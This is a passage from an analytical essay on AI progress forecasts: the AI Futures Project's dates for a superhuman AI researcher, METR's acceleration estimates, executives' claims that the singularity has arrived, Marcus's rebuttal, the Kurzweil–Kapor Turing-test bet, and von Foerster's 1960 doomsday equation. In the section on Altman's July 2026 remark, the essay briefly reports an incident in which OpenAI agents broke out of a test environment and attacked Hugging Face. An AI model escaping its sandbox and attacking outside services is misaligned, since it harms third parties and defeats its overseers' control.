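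Their main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so observers would have to judge which it would prefer. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is a system that can automate all white-collar work.

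In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Now the whole group expects it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

They estimated the date of SAR in several ways. "Research taste" in the first row means judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

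| What the method extends | How | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | Straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Current trend | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Straight line in how fast the speedup rises | July or December 2027 |
| Speedup reported by staff | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
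| Tom Davidson's toy model | Feedback from software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to a pace of 1.7 | Feedback | February 2027 (median) |

### How much comes from the curve?

Counting from the day of the update, the earliest date was three months away and the latest about nineteen months. The shape of the curve can't explain the whole spread. The latest date comes from an exponential and several earlier ones from straight lines, which would be impossible if the methods were extending the same quantity. Naam reports a rule of thumb that steady gains on the Epoch index correspond to steady doublings of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index can be an exponential in the time horizon.

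The first and last rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because the research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Adding feedback brings the date forward by five to seven months, but Lifland and colleagues attribute the difference both to the full model allowing for further automation and to its tendency to start with better research taste in September 2026. Elsewhere in the table, a disputed fact about the past matters as much as the curve's shape. The third method gives December 2027 if the staff's reports of their own speedup are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until twelve months ago.

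The effect of the curve's shape is much clearer when the data stay fixed. In one version of the forecast, the group required its model to match a pace of progress, with AI's help, of 1.2 times the historical level in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The excess over the historical level rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in those six months. The next table extrapolates from these two points to a pace of ten times the historical level, a threshold chosen only for illustration. The dates come from arithmetic, and the group does not forecast this way.

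| How the part above 1 grows | Pace reaches ten times the old level |
|---|---|
| By 0.5 every six months | Early 2035 |
| By a factor of 3.5 every six months | November 2027 |
| As a hyperbola | January 2027, about a week before it becomes infinite |

All three curves pass exactly through both points. Measurement error matters as much as the choice of curve. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, attributing 80% of the increase to AI would put its contribution at only 1.24 times. If the value for May were still right, the exponential in the middle row would then reach a tenfold pace in about 2036.

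Another weakness of the February date is that METR's estimate may have shown the model behind it to be wrong. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace to 1.7 by November 2026. To get the new date, the group kept the model, discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at what happened next in the rest. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, the few surviving histories may have matched for the wrong reasons. Requiring the histories to match the May value as well made the dates later, because the surviving histories then grew more slowly.

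Lifland and colleagues are open about most of this. They wrote quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They investigated why their earlier model had failed but reached no firm view. They also warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence.

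### How strong is the feedback?

Naam doubts that AI is yet much use for the work that would drive an explosion. He points out that METR's benchmark does not measure how well AI improves AI. In the fast scenario charted in *AI 2027*, models would by now handle tasks several months long. Naam estimates that this is more than a hundred times the length they manage reliably on real research. He also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

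His figures are for tasks that AI completes alone, while METR's estimate is for the pace of a whole company in which people use AI as an assistant. So AI could speed up research a good deal even if it could reliably finish only 16-minute tasks. But an SAR has to work without people, and the evidence on unaided work supports Naam's caution. In OpenAI's figures for October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. If the weakest of these skills improves slowly, the work will still need people and the feedback will remain weak.

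METR itself lists some reasons for doubt, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR could be underestimating progress if automation is about to spread to more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and were not confident.

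In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other explanations for the same jump. It might have been a one-time change, or companies might have tuned their models to the tests. He also doubts that fast gains in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, will carry over to most other jobs. A one-time jump would matter a great deal for the date, because it would leave AI growing exponentially at a faster rate, with no reason for the doubling time to keep shrinking.

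From public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models METR saw rule this out. Those models raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, though they span only a few months. His own forecast is a little more cautious than the group's, putting SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He observes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

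Feedback could also be weaker after the milestone than before it. A July 2026 report featured in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a singularity even once AI does all the research. For example, an experiment that takes a month to run would still take a month with a million AI researchers.

### If companies slow down

The forecast of an SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Like von Foerster's doomsday, it describes what happens if people carry on as they are, and the forecasters hope that they won't. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down so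 that safety measures could catch up.

If 2027 ends without an SAR after a long pause by every major company, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A partial slowdown, in which one company stops training for a few weeks or several delay their releases, would be harder to judge, because people would have to argue afterwards about whether it was substantial. The pace of progress offers an earlier check. On the hyperbola, it goes to infinity in January. On the exponential, it reaches about 2.3 times the historical level by May 2027 if the growth continues at half the recent rate, and about 3.5 times if it continues at the full rate. On the straight line, it reaches only 2.2 times. A second visit by METR could distinguish the hyperbola from the other curves within months, but if the uncertainty is as wide as last time, it would be hard to tell the others apart.

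## When is a threshold date a prediction, and when is it a figure of speech?

The AI Futures Project said what its Superhuman AI Researcher would be able to do, so people can argue in 2028 about whether a company has built one. Many statements about the Singularity give them much less to argue about. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of date apart:

1. Has the speaker named a quantity, something people can count or measure?
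2. Has the speaker named a level of it, or an event definite enough to do the same job?
3. Could an observer say on some particular day that the claim had failed?
4. Does the date stay put as time passes?

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates several times, but its April 2025 forecast is still on record, and the group has graded it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, or 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error.

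A threshold date is closer to a figure of speech when a new date replaces it and nobody counts the old one as a failed prediction. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025. When it didn't, he moved the date to 2026, according to Electrek (2026). A date can also stay the same while its meaning changes, as happened with Kurzweil's 2045.

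### Has the Singularity already happened?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kurzweil had used the same image in his reply to Kelly. It is an odd image for this claim, because in physics someone falling through the horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing special at the time. Altman names no quantity or level, so no observer could show that he was wrong. Later in the essay he makes Kelly's point by describing progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but a curve of that kind has no horizon to pass.

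Altman did not define the event horizon, but Fortune (2025) gave it a more definite meaning by telling readers that he meant the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman did write that AI was speeding up AI research, but he called this only a "larval version" of self-improvement and never said that the horizon lay there.

Altman's smaller predictions are easier to check. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". He didn't say how novel, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and if even a few of those solutions hold up, they would satisfy most readings of the prediction. For 2027, he wrote that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive. That can't fail, because if no such robots arrive, it will still be true that they might have. He thought the 2030s might not be "wildly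 different" in the most important ways but probably would be in other very important ways, which an observer in 2035 could confirm after almost any outcome.

In July 2026 Altman went further in a podcast interview: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require people to lose control of an AI and the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The second part, Jackson said, "didn't happen at all". These conditions could be checked, but they are Jackson's, not Altman's.

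Musk had already said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). On 31 January he posted a more modest claim, "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and a billionth of the Sun's output is about 19,000 times that, or 14 doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year, reaching even that level would take about 500 years. Musk didn't say that the early stages end at that level or any other, so his remark is compatible with a singularity that ends within a year and with one that lasts for centuries.

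He came closer to a prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, also in January. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and "no later than next year". That sets a deadline of December 2027 and a rough level of capability, although he proposed no way of measuring it. If a system outdid every mathematician but couldn't run a kitchen, Musk and his critics could both claim to have been right.

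Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, prefers to say that we are in the "foothills" of the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) groups the three men's remarks under its own definition of the singularity, "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". By that definition the singularity may well have begun, since METR's researchers guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But the Axios article also notes that people still choose the research goals and check the results, which would count against the claim under a stricter definition.

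### What did Marcus refute?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, answered in the summer of 2026 with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives had said what they meant and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked. He then tries several definitions.

If the Singularity means an age of abundance, Marcus says, it plainly hasn't come. If it means growth beyond human control, people can still switch the machines off, and a human at OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it means merging with computers through brain implants, as Kurzweil told *Time*, we are "clearly not there yet". To test for Good's machine, which would far surpass every human at every intellectual task, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By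 his count, current systems can do at most two of them.

Marcus's strongest reply is the one about Good's machine, because it rests on a list drawn up about eighteen months earlier. His reply to the idea that the Singularity is a wall nobody can see past is much weaker, since he says only that he doesn't think we have reached one. He also leaves out the mild definition that Axios uses, which is the most favourable to Altman and Musk.

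Marcus therefore refutes several claims that somebody could have made, but he can't refute Altman's, because Altman could always reply that he meant something else. The exercise does establish that the remark had no fixed meaning, which is a serious objection to it as a prediction. Marcus half concedes this in his subtitle, "Not that anyone even knows what that means."

His own forecast has a milder version of the same problem. He doubts there will be a single moment that our descendants call the Singularity, and says that if there is one, it won't come this decade. To score this forecast, people in 2030 would have to agree on what the word means, though the ten tasks would give them a place to start.

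### A bet with written rules

In 2002 Kurzweil made a testable prediction about AI when he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, human judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which.

The bet was the first on Long Bets, a project that Kevin Kelly, who later wrote the essay on the ever-near Singularity, had started with the writer Stewart Brand. As Wired explained at the time, a sceptic can respond to a grandiose claim by asking "Would you bet on that?", and the organisation keeps the terms public for as many decades as it takes. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) put up $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

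Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours interviewing each of three human "foils", which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to do two things to pass:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- achieve a median rank for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

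Kapor and Kurzweil each get a seat on the committee that runs the test, or can name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third.

The rules also give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, whereas the one-line version of the bet says "by 2029", which could mean before that year starts. A session has at least three rounds of interviews, but the rules don't say whether the computer must pass all of them or only one. They define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by any machine, even an external computer. Read strictly, that would disqualify nearly everyone by 2029. The committee will have to resolve this, and the two men can amend rules that prove unfair or unworkable.

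In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to win the bet by agreeing with them. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he instead published a conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was, and said he expected many more dubious claims before a real pass.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. If he wins, philosophers could still deny that the computer thinks, but it will be clear that Kapor has lost. Nothing comparable could settle whether Altman was right in July 2026.

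### How doomsday lost its "if"

Von Foerster used his doomsday equation to show in a striking way that accelerating growth leads to trouble. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he "does not really believe" that people would breed themselves to infinity in 66 years. In form, though, his doomsday resembles Kurzweil's bet more than Altman's remark, because it has a quantity that governments count, a level (infinity) and a date that never changed. Pedersen's date in July 2034 is similar, a half-joke that is still precise enough to turn out wrong.

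The original claim was conditional on growth continuing as before. Growth changed, so a world population of 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026 does not refute it. If the condition is dropped, the claim becomes an ordinary prediction that is false.

People began to leave out the condition almost at once. The *Time* article that reported von Foerster's disbelief also called him the latest "to cry extinction of the human race". He had partly invited this by writing that on doomsday "the clever population annihilates itself".

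He never explained himself afterwards either. MacEachern, who went through his papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds that he had trained as a magician and "never broke character". In an early draft, humanity choked to death, but he and his students changed the word to "squeezed" because it was funnier. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply. He then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

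Sixty years later, writers repeated the date but left out nearly everything else. Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024) describes humanity breeding itself "to oblivion". Slovenske novice's *Avstrijski znanstvenik napovedal datum konca sveta* (2025) presents the equation as an attempt to calculate when humanity will die out, with the population dropping from its peak to zero on the day. The equation's curve has no such drop, and it does not describe what follows the singularity.

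The corrections also introduced errors. In December 2024 a Threads post announced that someone had set a date for the end of the world. SEE Check's *Incorrect calculations of global overpopulation* (2024) rightly rated this false, but described von Foerster's curve as exponential, with the population doubling every year. A population of three billion in 1960 that doubled every year would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2026. ARY News' *World Ends in 2026?* (2026) denies that von Foerster predicted a sudden apocalypse, but says a few lines later that he essentially expected the human race to die off.

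By the autumn of 2026, articles denying the claim carried the same headlines as articles repeating it. The full headline of Fakti's *Mathematical Forecast* (2026) says the world will end tomorrow, and the article's first sentence says it won't. Sakshi Post's *Will the World End on November 13, 2026?* found that people had begun to connect solar storms and a 1964 Egyptian newspaper cutting to the date. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* was one of the few to mention the margin of 5.5 years either way, which is too wide for a countdown to a single day.

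A week before the 1960 paper's doomsday date, a Threads user posted a picture of the paper and told everyone to prepare for the end. The user was then surprised that so many people took the post seriously, according to IBTimes UK's *'End of the World' Is 12 Days Away, According to 1960 Study* (2026). Von Foerster faced a similar problem, because a reader who sees only a date and the word "doomsday" can't tell that the writer is exaggerating on purpose.

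### What a vivid date is good for

Even so, the paper attracted more readers than most demographers can expect. MacEachern regards it as a model of its kind, and in the Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), he calls it "a good trick" to use an absurd claim to make people notice a real problem.

One of those readers, a woman in Nova Scotia, saw the *Time* article within days and wrote to von Foerster that women would soon bring the numbers down if the law let them choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept her letter until he died. MacEachern suggests that he may have had this solution in mind. *Time* reported a harsher one, heavy taxes on families with more than two children. A frightening date like this one draws attention to a problem without settling what people should do about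 it.

There is also no sign that the paper caused the fall in births that followed. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports better examples from a "Doomsday Conference" held in Vienna to mark the day. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to act, and the worst did not happen. On this account, a warning works when the danger is credible and avoidable. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer was also growing, so people could check whether the danger was real without waiting for the catastrophe.

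When a warning helps prevent a disaster, it looks like a failed prediction, so it is unfair to count every predicted disaster that didn't happen as a mistake. But forecasters can always use this as an excuse. A warning therefore needs some earlier sign that could have turned out differently, such as a measured hole in the ozone layer or a growth rate that someone has to report every year.

Some people at the conference worried that dramatic warnings about AI backfire. The more dangerous companies say their systems are, the more attractive those systems look to investors and to governments that want an advantage over their rivals. When an executive announces that the Singularity is here, listeners can't easily tell whether it is a warning, a boast or a sales pitch.

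The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set to 85 seconds before midnight in January 2026, is obviously a metaphor, because its seconds don't measure anything and nobody expects midnight in a minute and a half. A calendar date used as a metaphor is easier to mistake for a prediction, because people regularly use calendar dates for real events.

### Vague and roughly right

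A speaker can fail the four tests and still be right about where things are going. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the public by the most and AI experts by somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but not by much. Todd found that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

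He compares forecast figures with the actual results. For a panel he joined in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were much too slow.

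The failed forecasts were not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Forecasters who bet that it wouldn't were wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. Most of them, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP. Some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and still had two months to run. Todd thinks his own revenue figure of $225 billion may prove too high.

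Whether "almost everyone was too slow" depends partly on which forecasters were surveyed and about which year. Epoch AI compared another survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, and found them "basically right" on FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The big exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where the forecast was 62% and the result 82%.

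The rule for company leaders is also looser than it sounds, because it allows a claim to take up to three times as long as promised. This hardly matters over six months, but it turns five years into fifteen. With the same allowance, Musk's 2024 prediction of general AI within about a year would not count as wrong until roughly 2027. The rule also needs a stated interval to multiply, so it can't be applied to the claim that we are already in the Singularity.
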